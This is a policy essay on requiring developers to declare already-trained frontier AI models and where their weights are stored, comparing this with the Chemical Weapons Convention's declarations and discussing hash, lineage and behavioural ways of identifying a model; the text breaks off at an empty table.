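# Declaring already-trained frontier AI models and where their weights are stored

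## Model weights, thresholds and declarations

In a baseline declaration of AI models, a developer (the organisation that trained a model) would make a one-time list of the relevant models it already has on the day a rule takes effect. A fuller version would add where the developer keeps them and how many copies exist. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent from arms control, since it required states to account for weapons they already held. The AI proposal concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. Each model is a set of computer files that remain after training ends and can remain after the developer discontinues the product built on them.

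### What training leaves behind

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical parameters, set during training, that determine what a model's output contains.

Training starts with nearly random weights. A program feeds the model text and has it predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The program then measures how far the prediction was from the real text, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts the weight in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. When the developer stops training, the weights stay as they are. Anyone with the weights, the comparatively short code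 that arranges them, and suitable computers can run the model.

Model weights can be copied like any other file, and the copy is identical to the original, which stays where it was. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes (about four and a half bits per weight), which fits on a single hard drive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can isolate as discrete digital artefacts, with research know-how, which is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. A declaration of weights can therefore list a definite object, though copies of it may exist in several places.

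Weights also do not wear out. When a developer retires a model, it usually switches off the servers that offer it, because serving costs grow with the number of models on offer, but this need not affect the weight files. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring past models back. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made an exception and did not shut that model down entirely. Further training can also give a stored model new abilities. The French company Mistral trained its Large 4 for three extra weeks before publishing the weights, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter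 Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

### Terms and units

Most rules on frontier models sort them by the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, which are roughly numbers with a decimal point. For example, multiplying 0.31 by 2.7 is one FLOP.

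Training compute is the total number of such operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two ways to estimate it. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from about two operations per weight for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out the corrections. The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached.

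The figures needed for both methods are public for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training the version with 32 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main phase, which gives 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 5.5 × 10¹², or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This phase used 512 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 chips for 35 days. At the peak speed that the Commission uses for this type of chip, 989 trillion operations a second, the chips could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so they ran at about 30 per cent of peak. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent, which would make an estimate of training compute based only on the chips and dates about 65 per cent too high.

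A threshold is the level of training compute or capability above which a model must be declared. Existing laws set compute thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Olmo 3 is below all of them.

A checkpoint is a saved state of the weights during or after training. Developers save checkpoints to recover from crashes and to study how a model develops, and how many they save depends largely on habit. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) counts 154 public checkpoints for each size of Pythia, a family of small research models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports one checkpoint for roughly every 4 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model, or some 1,400 over its main training phase, and one for every 210 billion tokens for the Swiss model Apertus-8B, or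 about 70 over a run more than twice as long.

A derived model is one made from another by further training, compression or merging, or by training on the original model's outputs. Ettinger and colleagues used one base model to make both Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which does not. Product names don't reliably show which models are separate. The "thinking" mode of Apertus 1.5 is only a setting that the user switches on with each request, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) notes that some companies offer it at a separate address, as though it were another model.

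A copy is one stored or loaded instance of a set of weights, so a backup on a disk and the same weights in the memory of a running server are two copies. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, is one whose weights anyone may download. Its developer cannot take the weights back because, as NTIA points out, people who have downloaded them can pass them on by other means even after the original site removes them.

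### Four duties that are easy to confuse

Declaring a model means telling a verifier, the person or body that will check the statement, that the model exists and giving certain facts about it. The duty comes from having the model, so it applies even if no customer has used the model and the developer does not plan to sell it. The verifier does not grant or refuse permission.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that governments require developers to register a frontier model in a national database before the public gets access to it. They considered requiring registration earlier but decided against it for now, because developers work through many versions that they never release and because early figures on capability and training compute would be unreliable. They accept that a model can do harm before release, for instance if its weights leak or its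 developer loses control of it during testing. They also set their example thresholds above every model deployed before January 2024, to limit what they call "retroactive overhead". These choices are reasonable for a light registry, but they exclude older and unreleased models, which make up much of what a baseline declaration is meant to capture.

A licence is permission that an authority can refuse or withdraw. McKernon and colleagues compare AI licences to those that doctors and drug manufacturers need, and leave licensing out of their registry because they think AI safety standards are too immature to enforce through it. A government could require declarations without licensing anything, and being listed would not make a model lawful or unlawful.

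Chip reporting covers who owns the specialised processors, where they are and perhaps what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "declared" to mean self-reported, but applies it to uses of computing power. It separates checking declared uses from looking for undeclared ones, in either known or hidden data centres, and covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for months. A stored model that isn't running occupies no chips, so a developer could report every chip truthfully and still leave a finished model off its list. Chip records are still indirectly relevant to existing models, because chips were needed to train them and will be needed again to run them for many users.

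A baseline declaration covers models a developer has already trained, while a notice covers what it plans to train. EU law already requires notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, and the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. Such a notice is partly a forecast, since the developer may abandon the run or change its size. For a future run, the developer and verifier can agree beforehand which records the developer will keep, but for a model from 2024 the verifier has to work with whatever records survive. A baseline also starts to go out of date the next day, so it would be of limited use without some form of notice to follow it.

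### The question in three parts

A proposal that developers declare existing models would need to specify which models to declare, what to state about each one, and who receives the declaration. It could cover only models on the market or also those in internal use, and its scope would also depend on the threshold and on whether it included checkpoints, derived models and models the developer has since deleted. A name, a date and a figure for training compute would identify a model, while storage sites, the number of copies and the names of people with access would help somebody find and protect it. The summary list in McKernon and colleagues' proposal includes size, training compute, training data and a description of security standards, but no storage sites. The recipient might be a national regulator, an international body, another government or the public, and a developer might agree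 to give a list to one of these but oppose giving the same list to another.

An invented developer, Larkmoor, shows how much depends on the first choice. Larkmoor has released three models:

- Lark-1 has 70 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, for a training compute of 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It is open-weight.
- Lark-2 has 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, for 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Lark-2 Coder is Lark-2 after a little further training on program code.

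Staff also use Lark-3, which Larkmoor has not released. It has 400 billion weights and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. During the three main training runs, Larkmoor saved a checkpoint every 200 billion tokens, much as the makers of Apertus-8B did, and it has kept all 375 checkpoints. It stores each finished model at two sites and each checkpoint at one. It also has each released model loaded on 40 servers, and Lark-3 on ten.

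| What Larkmoor must list | Entries |
|---|---|
| Released models above 10²⁵ FLOP, one entry per main training run | 1 |
| Finished models above 10²⁶ FLOP, released or not | 1 |
| All released models | 3 |
| All finished models, released or not | 4 |
| Every saved set of weights above 10²⁵ FLOP, checkpoints included | 267 |
| Every saved set of weights | 379 |
| Every copy under Larkmoor's control | 513 |

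Of the two lists with a single entry, one contains Lark-2, with Coder included in its entry, and the other contains Lark-3, Larkmoor's largest model by training compute and the one outsiders know least about. Under the example thresholds of McKernon and colleagues, the registry would start out empty, because the released models are too small and Lark-3 would enter only on release. This assumes that none of the models has the dangerous specialist abilities for which they set a lower threshold. Even the longest list is incomplete, because Larkmoor published the weights of Lark-1 and cannot know how many copies other people hold.

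The length of these lists also depends on how often a developer saves its model's weights during training, which has little to do with risk. If Larkmoor had saved its weights every 4 billion tokens, as the Olmo team did, it would have 18,750 checkpoints to declare instead of 375, even though its four finished models would be the same.

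## How the Chemical Weapons Convention handled existing stocks and past production

The invented developer Larkmoor would have listed between one and 513 entries, depending on the counting rule. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had a similar difficulty with shells, drums and disused factories, so they wrote detailed counting rules into the treaty to prevent each state from choosing its own. The Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Members send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, carries out the inspections.

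### What states had to declare

Article III of the Convention requires each state to submit its declarations within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, even if it has nothing to report. Tanzman and Kellman (2000), in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that a state with no chemical weapons, no weapons factories and no chemical industry may never have to make another declaration.

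Each state declares whether it owns or possesses chemical weapons, and whether there are any in a place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. If so, it gives their precise location and total quantity, a detailed inventory, and a general plan for destroying them. It also reports weapons on its territory that another state owns and controls, for example at a foreign military base.

Part IV(A) of the Verification Annex prescribes the form of the inventory. For each storage facility, the state gives the name, the geographical coordinates and a site diagram showing the boundary and the position of the bunkers or storage areas. It identifies each chemical by its systematic name, its structural formula and its number in a standard registry, if it has one. It also lists the type of munition or container, the size or calibre, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in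 each. An entry for one bunker might record 2,000 artillery shells of 155 millimetres, each holding 5 kilograms of sulfur mustard, or ten tonnes in total. The state must also declare empty munitions, giving their number, fill volume and intended chemical.

The annex also closes loopholes in how states count their stocks. A binary weapon keeps two chemicals apart until shortly before use, when they react to form the poison. The state must declare how much poison the key ingredient would yield if the reaction were complete, so storing the ingredients separately does not reduce its declared stock. It must declare a mixture under the most toxic chemical in it.

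A state declares chemical weapons that it has sent or received since 1 January 1946, if the amount exceeded one tonne of a chemical in a year. It gives the dates, the countries involved and, as precisely as possible, where the items are now. If its records of transfers between 1946 and 1970 are incomplete, the annex allows it to submit whatever information it still has and explain why it cannot give the rest.

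Article III also requires a state to declare every production facility it has had since 1946, including those that closed decades ago, and laboratories and test sites that it built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons. A state that gave up its weapons long before the treaty therefore has no stock to declare, but still has to declare its factories. Britain, which abandoned its programme in the 1950s, was in this position.

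The Convention has separate rules for old and abandoned chemical weapons. Old weapons are those made before 1925, or made between 1925 and 1946 and now too decayed to use. Abandoned weapons are those that a state left on another state's territory without its consent after 1 January 1925, such as the shells that Japan left in China. States must declare both kinds with all the information available, and for abandoned weapons this applies to both the state that left them and the state that now has them. Each state may decide whether to declare weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or weapons dumped at sea before 1985, so the negotiators knowingly accepted an incomplete count.

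### Inspection and destruction

By the time it submits its declaration, a state must secure its storage sites and stop moving weapons out of them, except to destroy them. It may maintain the weapons but may not replace the chemical or modify the munitions. Inspectors arrive promptly after the declaration to identify the chemicals and count the munitions, and they seal the stores to reveal any removal during the count. They have access to every part of the site and choose which items to examine. They can also tag individual munitions for sampling, and the sampling must take place before destruction ends. Inspectors return at unpredictable times, with 48 hours' notice, until the site is empty.

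Article IV of the Convention requires a state to destroy its chemical weapons. For the most dangerous category, which includes nerve agents and sulfur mustard, the annex requires the state to destroy at least 1 per cent within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten, or 15 with an extension. Inspectors receive at least four hours' notice of each shipment to a destruction plant, check what arrives and watch the destruction. The amounts leaving storage, reaching the plant and being processed there must match, and the accounting ends when no weapons are left. Article V gives a state 90 days to close its production facilities, then requires it to destroy them or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use.

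Eight states declared stockpiles totaling about 72,300 tonnes of chemicals. Fourteen states had declared a total of 97 production facilities before Syria declared another in 2026. The United States was the last to finish destroying a declared stockpile, in July 2023, 11 years after the latest date the treaty allowed.

These inspections mainly test whether what a declaration says is true. Inspectors have a harder time testing whether it omits anything it should contain, because they start from the sites it lists. The treaty lets a member request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

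### Stocks missing from first declarations

At least three states left chemical weapons out of their first declarations. Albania was a member from the treaty's first day but did not declare its stock of about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly sulfur mustard, until 2003. The communist government had acquired the chemicals decades earlier, and officials of a later government came across the containers in a bunker. The omission seems to have resulted from lost records, not a plan to keep the weapons.

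Libya joined the convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard and more than 3,000 empty aerial bombs. This was most of its stockpile, but Muammar Gaddafi's government did not declare the weapons that were ready to fire. After Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared a further stock, which included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard. Inspectors confirmed the new declaration in January 2012.

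Syria is the longest and best documented case. According to the OPCW's ten-year review, *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), Syria submitted its declaration on 23 October 2013, nine days after the treaty took effect for it, and declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. That first declaration covered 46 facilities at 26 locations, according to an OPCW report from 2025. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities by July 2018.

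Other members doubted Syria's declaration within months. In April 2014 the OPCW sent a team of experts, later called the Declaration Assessment Team, to check it. Syria said that many of the original documents did not exist or that it could not obtain them, so the team interviewed people from the weapons programme, visited sites, took samples and asked the government to explain inconsistencies. By 2023 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times. It had added a production facility, four research and development facilities, work on five more chemical agents and several thousand munitions, some of which it only acknowledged informally. Even so, the OPCW could not establish what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients, a large amount compared with the 1,300 tonnes declared.

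Chemical attacks provided further evidence that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors had confirmed by September 2014 that all the declared weapons in the most dangerous category were gone, yet Syrian government forces used the nerve agent sarin in April 2017. The member states concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy everything. Even if the sarin was made after 2014, its makers would have needed undeclared ingredients and a place to work. But inspectors still had not found a hidden stockpile. From April 2021 the government refused a visa to the assessment team's lead technical expert, and the regular rounds of consultation stopped.

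Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), as of May 2026 more than 100 locations besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited over 20 since March 2025. Samples from decaying buried barrels contained chemical warfare agent. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared, and the Syrian army was investigating. Also in May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites in the centre and the northern coastal region, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

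Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* reports that the finds included 54 aerial bombs. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, counts more than 70 bombs and rockets in all and calls Syria's 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. According to the United Nations' *'Momentous Discovery' Marks 'Major Leap Forward' in Accountability for Syria's Chemical Weapons*, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that its findings needed careful, depoliticised checking. Although Syria's new leaders have reasons to blame the old ones, the inspectors were at the sites themselves, and the weapons fit doubts they had reported since 2014.

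Syria then amended its declaration again to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Hammoud (2026) reports in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* that inspectors checked the inventories on site and found that they matched the new declaration. In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014.

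The work in Syria was still going on in late 2026. By October, Syria had given the OPCW an archive of 100,000 documents (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program*). In early November, the OPCW's team identified what it believes to be more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Later that month, its director-general said that Syria had agreed to speed up the work (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). As of May, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised about the declaration since 2014 were still open. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts that a "100-percent accurate declaration" will ever be possible (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

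In all three countries, the hidden or forgotten weapons came to light under a later government that had no reason to protect them. The declarations still helped. Syria's declaration gave inspectors a written account to compare with samples and interviews, and most of its 17 amendments came while Assad was firmly in power. But it took 12 years and a change of government before well-founded suspicion led to the discovery of actual bombs.

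### How far the comparison holds for AI models

The treaty could require a complete list of chemical weapons partly because it banned them all. No state may keep even one chemical shell, so Article III sets no minimum size for current stocks. A similar rule for AI models would cover even a small research model on a student's laptop, which is why the AI proposals need a threshold. The ban also made omissions easier to prove. An undeclared chemical bomb is a violation wherever inspectors find it, but inspectors who found an undeclared model would still have to show that it was above the threshold and that the developer already had it on the baseline date.

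A look-back period could also be used without a ban. A rule could require a developer to declare every model above the threshold that it had trained since a chosen date, even if it no longer had the weights, just as Britain had to declare factories for weapons it had given up. An allowance like the one for transfers before 1970 would also be useful. Larkmoor could report Lark-1's size, training data and approximate dates, and say that it had not kept the logs needed to establish the rest. This is better than forcing it to invent a precise figure, though a dishonest developer could also claim that its records were lost. Syria made that claim for years, and the documents found in 2026 show why a verifier should ask for evidence of the loss.

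Article III contains one rule for chemicals that states may lawfully keep and use, which covers riot control agents such as tear gas. These are legal for policing but not for war. A state must give the name, formula and registry number of each agent it holds for riot control, and update the list within 30 days of a change. The rule doesn't require it to report quantities or storage sites, or to plan to destroy anything. This is a closer precedent for lawful models than the rules for weapons stockpiles, and much less intrusive. Anyone who wants developers to disclose storage sites as well needs an argument that doesn't rest on the stockpile rules, because those were part of a plan to eliminate the weapons.

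Destruction gave the chemical declarations an end point, which a list of working AI models would lack. Apart from corrections, the list of weapons could only get shorter, and once all the weapons were destroyed, inspectors could compare the total destroyed with the total declared, which gave them a second count of the whole stock. A verifier of AI models would not get a second count, because developers go on using their models and may keep the weights after retiring them, as Anthropic has promised to do. The freeze on movement and modification would not work for models either. Larkmoor loads Lark-2 onto new servers whenever demand rises, and it made Lark-2 Coder by modifying Lark-2. Nuclear safeguards are a closer comparison on this point, because they follow material that stays in civil use.

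Without an end point, the duty to amend becomes much more important. Article III explicitly requires updates only for riot control agents, though another part of the annex gives states 180 days to report old or abandoned weapons that they discover later. Syria's 17 amendments mostly disclosed things it should have declared in 2013. For AI models, most amendments would be routine reports that a developer had trained or deleted a model. A developer that had left a model out of the baseline could therefore add it later as if it were new. Each entry would need the date when training ended, with some evidence for it, so that the verifier could tell late admissions from new models. Tanzman and Kellman warned that if many states file late or inaccurate declarations, a serious violation could get "lost in the noise". A rule that made Larkmoor report every checkpoint would create the same risk by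 multiplying amendments.

Weight in tonnes works as a measure for chemicals because it roughly tracks the harm that a stock can do. Ten tonnes of mustard can fill about ten times as many shells as one tonne. The number of copies of a model does not track harm in this way. Suppose that Larkmoor stores each of Lark-3's 400 billion weights in two bytes. One copy then takes up 800 gigabytes, and the 12 copies of the finished model (two in storage and ten on servers) take up 9.6 terabytes. If Larkmoor deleted 11 of them, it would destroy 92 per cent of its stock by volume, far more than the treaty's 45 per cent target for the seventh year. Yet it could load the last copy onto the same ten servers and run the model as before. The number of copies still matters for security, because a thief could steal any of them, but training compute or tested abilities would be a better measure of what the developer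 can do.

The format of the chemical inventory is still useful if it records identity instead of mass. Larkmoor could state which model it has, in what form, at which site, and on how many disks or servers. Chemists already had standard names and registry numbers for most of the substances, whereas developers name their models as they like. A fingerprint computed from the weight file could identify exact copies, but it would change completely if Larkmoor altered a single weight. One way to handle such cases, based on the binary weapons rule, is to fix a convention in advance, even a slightly artificial one, so that a developer cannot shorten its list by splitting or relabelling its models.

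Copying causes a more serious problem for inspection. Removing a shell from a bunker leaves a gap, and a broken seal shows that somebody has been inside. Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so even a perfect count of the files at a declared site cannot rule out another copy elsewhere. Inspectors would need to know who had read the file and where the data had gone, which older records may not show. A copy is also far easier to hide than the barrels in Syria, because it can sit on a disk in a drawer and leaves no chemical residue. The barrels needed a burial site and still contained traces of chemical agent when inspectors dug into them. A baseline declaration can therefore state what the developer knows about copies, but inspectors could hardly confirm that it lists them all.

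Past training is easier to investigate than current copies of the weights. A frontier training run needs chips, electricity, staff and usually a lot of money, and suppliers and former employees hold some of the records. Chemical weapons factories left similar evidence, and inspectors learned much from the people and documents of Syria's programme that they could not learn from the declared sites. But a chemical weapons factory existed mainly to make weapons, so its address alone was informative, whereas a data centre that trained Lark-3 may have spent the following month serving customers or training a weather model. The declaration should therefore cover the training run, with its dates and the chips it used, and the building's address matters only as part of that record.

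Finally, governments made the chemical declarations, whereas most frontier models belong to companies, which makes verification easier in some respects. The OPCW could not make Assad's government issue a visa, but a national regulator can demand a company's records, question its staff and fine it if it lies. A signed list would make this easier, because the regulator could point to a specific false statement instead of a vague suspicion. The treaty's wording on places under a state's "jurisdiction or control" also suits AI models. If Larkmoor keeps Lark-3 in another company's data centre abroad, both companies could be required to report it, much as Article III makes a state report weapons that another state keeps on its territory. The regulator could then check the two reports against each other, but only if the data centre's owner knows what its customer has stored there, which it often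 does not.

The advantage disappears when a government has its own reasons to keep a model secret, for example because its army uses the model. An international body would then depend on lists that governments had collected from their own developers. It would have to deal with an uncooperative state much as the OPCW dealt with Syria between 2013 and 2024, but without physical material to sample.

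## What counts as one model

Before anyone can check a list of models, the developer and the verifier have to agree on what one entry stands for. Larkmoor has 379 saved sets of weights but has done only three main training runs. It could identify a model by the exact bytes of the weight file, by its lineage (the training run and earlier models it came from), or by its behaviour (how it responds to inputs).

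### Exact bytes

A cryptographic hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function reads the file in blocks of 64 bytes and mixes each block into a running value of 256 bits, so that a change anywhere in the file scrambles the final value. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Two different files have about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of sharing a hash by accident.

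Larkmoor could file the hash of Lark-3 without handing over the weights. If an inspector later computed the same hash from a file on Larkmoor's servers, that file would be the one Larkmoor had declared. The filing would also show that the file existed by the filing date, so Larkmoor could not present it as a new model the following year. But a hash doesn't show whether a file contains a model, so at some point an inspector has to see the file itself.

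An inspector learns much less from a mismatch, since a tiny change to a single weight gives the model a new hash even though it works as before. Storing the model at lower precision changes far more of the file. To run Lark-3 on cheaper hardware, Larkmoor could round each 16-bit weight to one of 16 levels, which needs only four bits per weight and shrinks the file from 800 gigabytes to about 200. The two files would have almost nothing in common byte for byte, though the smaller model would answer most questions much as the original does.

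Even identical weights can have several hashes. Large models usually come as many files, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* by C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content came from. A developer can split the same weights differently, so the rule would have to fix the file format and the order. For compressed copies, the developer could also hand over its compression program. With simple rounding, an inspector who ran the program on the declared original should get exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash.

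### Lineage

Under a lineage rule, Lark-2, Lark-2 Coder and the 75 checkpoints from their training run count as one model. This rule is difficult to apply because lineage depends on a model's history, and developers keep most of the records themselves. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing model files, had 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) describes the site's record of which model came from which as almost entirely "on the honor system".

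Signed statements would make such records harder to alter afterwards. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that a developer sign a statement about each training run, listing the versions of the data and code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and the resulting files. Because the signature covers the hash of the weights, nobody can attach the statement to a different model. The signature shows who made the statement, but a developer can still sign a false one. The proposal is a position paper with a plan for testing but no measured error rates. It would quarantine files that arrive without enough evidence, which suits a company deciding whether to install somebody else's model but would be hard for a regulator to do to a model that a company has been running since 2024.

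A verifier can get stronger evidence by repeating part of the training. It can't simply train the model again and compare the results, because two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, instead have the developer save checkpoints and publish a hash of them after each pass through the data. The verifier then picks segments at random, restarts from the saved state and sees whether the same steps lead to the next one. If a developer has faked a fraction s of the segments, k checks catch it with a probability of at least

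1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If a fifth of the run is fake, ten checks will catch it about 89 per cent of the time. The full method also compares statistics from the run with those from the verifier's own training run. In tests on three types of network, it rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cheats and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.906 and 0.976.

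Those networks had at most 500,000 weights, and Lark-3 has 800,000 times as many. The verifier's run also brought the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of training the model once, which rules out the full method for a frontier model. The spot checks alone are more realistic. Repeating the training between two of Lark-3's 250 checkpoints would take 0.4 per cent of the original computation, so ten checks would take 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than it took to train Lark-1. But small rounding differences between machines build up over the thousands of steps in each interval, and it is unclear how large a discrepancy the verifier should accept. Larkmoor also published no hashes during training, so it has had time to construct a false record. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which attackers forged logs that passed an earlier version of this check, using less computation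 than honest training.

A model's weights also contain evidence of its ancestry, because further training usually changes them only a little. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the weights of two models with compatible designs after removing the structure that training gives all models of this kind. In tests on small networks and GPT-2 models, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when the descendant had been fine-tuned, compressed or had some of its weights removed. The method also correctly sorted ten public LLaMA-2 models into three related and seven unrelated ones. The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first.

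*modelDNA* uses only a sample of each model's weights to sort pairs of models into eight kinds of relationship, and gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. Its developers consider a false accusation the worst error, and made having no false positives a condition of release. A verifier of declarations could reasonably be less strict, since a match would only lead it to ask for records. Both methods need access to both models' weights, so inspectors would probably have to run the comparison on the developer's computers for unreleased models.

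### Behaviour

An outsider who can't see a model's weights can still send it questions and study the replies, but asking the model what it is doesn't work. In August 2026 a model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, without its developer's name. Xi (2026) reports in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* that users tried about 300 times to get the truth from such models and received no credible answer.

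Xi proposes a protocol with four stages:

- Find archived web pages that show the model's specifications at launch, such as the longest input it accepts.
- Compare these with the platform's catalogue. For Ox Alpha, two specifications cut the list from 422 models to six.
- Send the same texts to the anonymous model and each candidate, and compare how many tokens each service counts. If two models divide text into tokens in the same way, the difference stays constant, because it comes only from hidden instructions that the service adds.
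- Test the model's behaviour for supporting evidence.

Ox Alpha's token count was exactly 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on every text in the main set. Three unrelated models also appeared to match on short texts alone, but none did on the full set of 20. Xi's measurements of 23 August pointed to the GLM-5.3 line, and the official announcement confirmed it three days later. The older GLM-5.2 also passed the token test, so only the specifications distinguished it from GLM-5.3.

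Xi also looked at ten anonymous releases whose developers had since become known. In seven cases the launch specifications matched the official ones exactly, in two they differed only in precision, and in one they matched partly. This shows that specifications are usually consistent, but Xi did not try to identify those ten models from scratch. The protocol needs a public service and nothing else from the developer, so it could not be used on a model without one, such as Lark-3.

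Other methods test whether one model descends from another. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text replies from the suspect model, but it also needs the possible parent's scores for each candidate next token, which a developer would have to supply for its declared models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles several possible parents at once and identifies only those that resemble the suspect significantly more than expected. The user can set the rate of false attributions in advance, though this rate is strictly guaranteed only as the number of tests grows large. A verifier would need access to all the possible parents, and could at least use a baseline declaration to find out which models to ask for.

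*Stemma* assumes that nobody has altered the model or its interface to evade the test, but a developer with something to hide has a strong incentive to do so. Service providers also substitute one model for another. Xi cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which about 46 per cent of the fingerprint checks failed.

Behaviour is a poor basis for counting models. The same weights can behave differently when given new instructions or switched to a "thinking" mode, while two separately trained models can give similar answers. Behavioural tests are more useful for deciding whether a change to a known model is important.

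### How the EU defines a model

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model begins with its large initial training run, and whatever the same company later does to it counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. The Commission suggests treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For the open-weight Lark-1, that threshold would be 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training.

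The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, a voluntary code that accompanies the law, distinguishes between versions of a single model, which can be fine-tuned for different purposes or have different tools or safety measures. When a company assesses risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safety measures, and any in wide use. When it compares models, "model" means a single version. The company's report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must describe the versions the company offers or uses. One report may cover several models if their assessments depend on each other.

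This approach works for assessing risk, but it doesn't give a fixed count. If Larkmoor connected Lark-2 to a web browser, it would have a new version even though the weights hadn't changed. A baseline declaration should still give the same attention to versions with few safety measures. A thief would most want a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, even though customers may never see it.

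The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, also part of the Code, has a "Model authenticity" field for evidence of the model's provenance and authenticity "where available", such as a secure hash if the company distributes the files, or the web address if it offers the model as a service. A web address is weak evidence because the company can replace the weights behind it without changing the address. A baseline declaration would most need a hash of the weights that the company keeps to itself, but the form does not specifically ask for one.

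In another field, the company lists the general-purpose models it modified to make this one, but only if they were already on the market. If Larkmoor built its next product from a model it had never put on the market, it would write "N/A". The form handles changes over time fairly well. Companies update it when the model changes and, under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release. A verifier could compare those versions to see when the company's account changed.

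### Seven hard cases

The table below applies a simple version of each rule. Under the exact-bytes rule, every weight file with a new hash is a new entry. Under the lineage rule, each main training run gets an entry, and later work on the same model is an amendment. Under the behaviour rule, a large change in results on agreed tests requires a new entry, a small change requires an amendment, and unchanged results require neither.

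| Case | Exact bytes | Lineage | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
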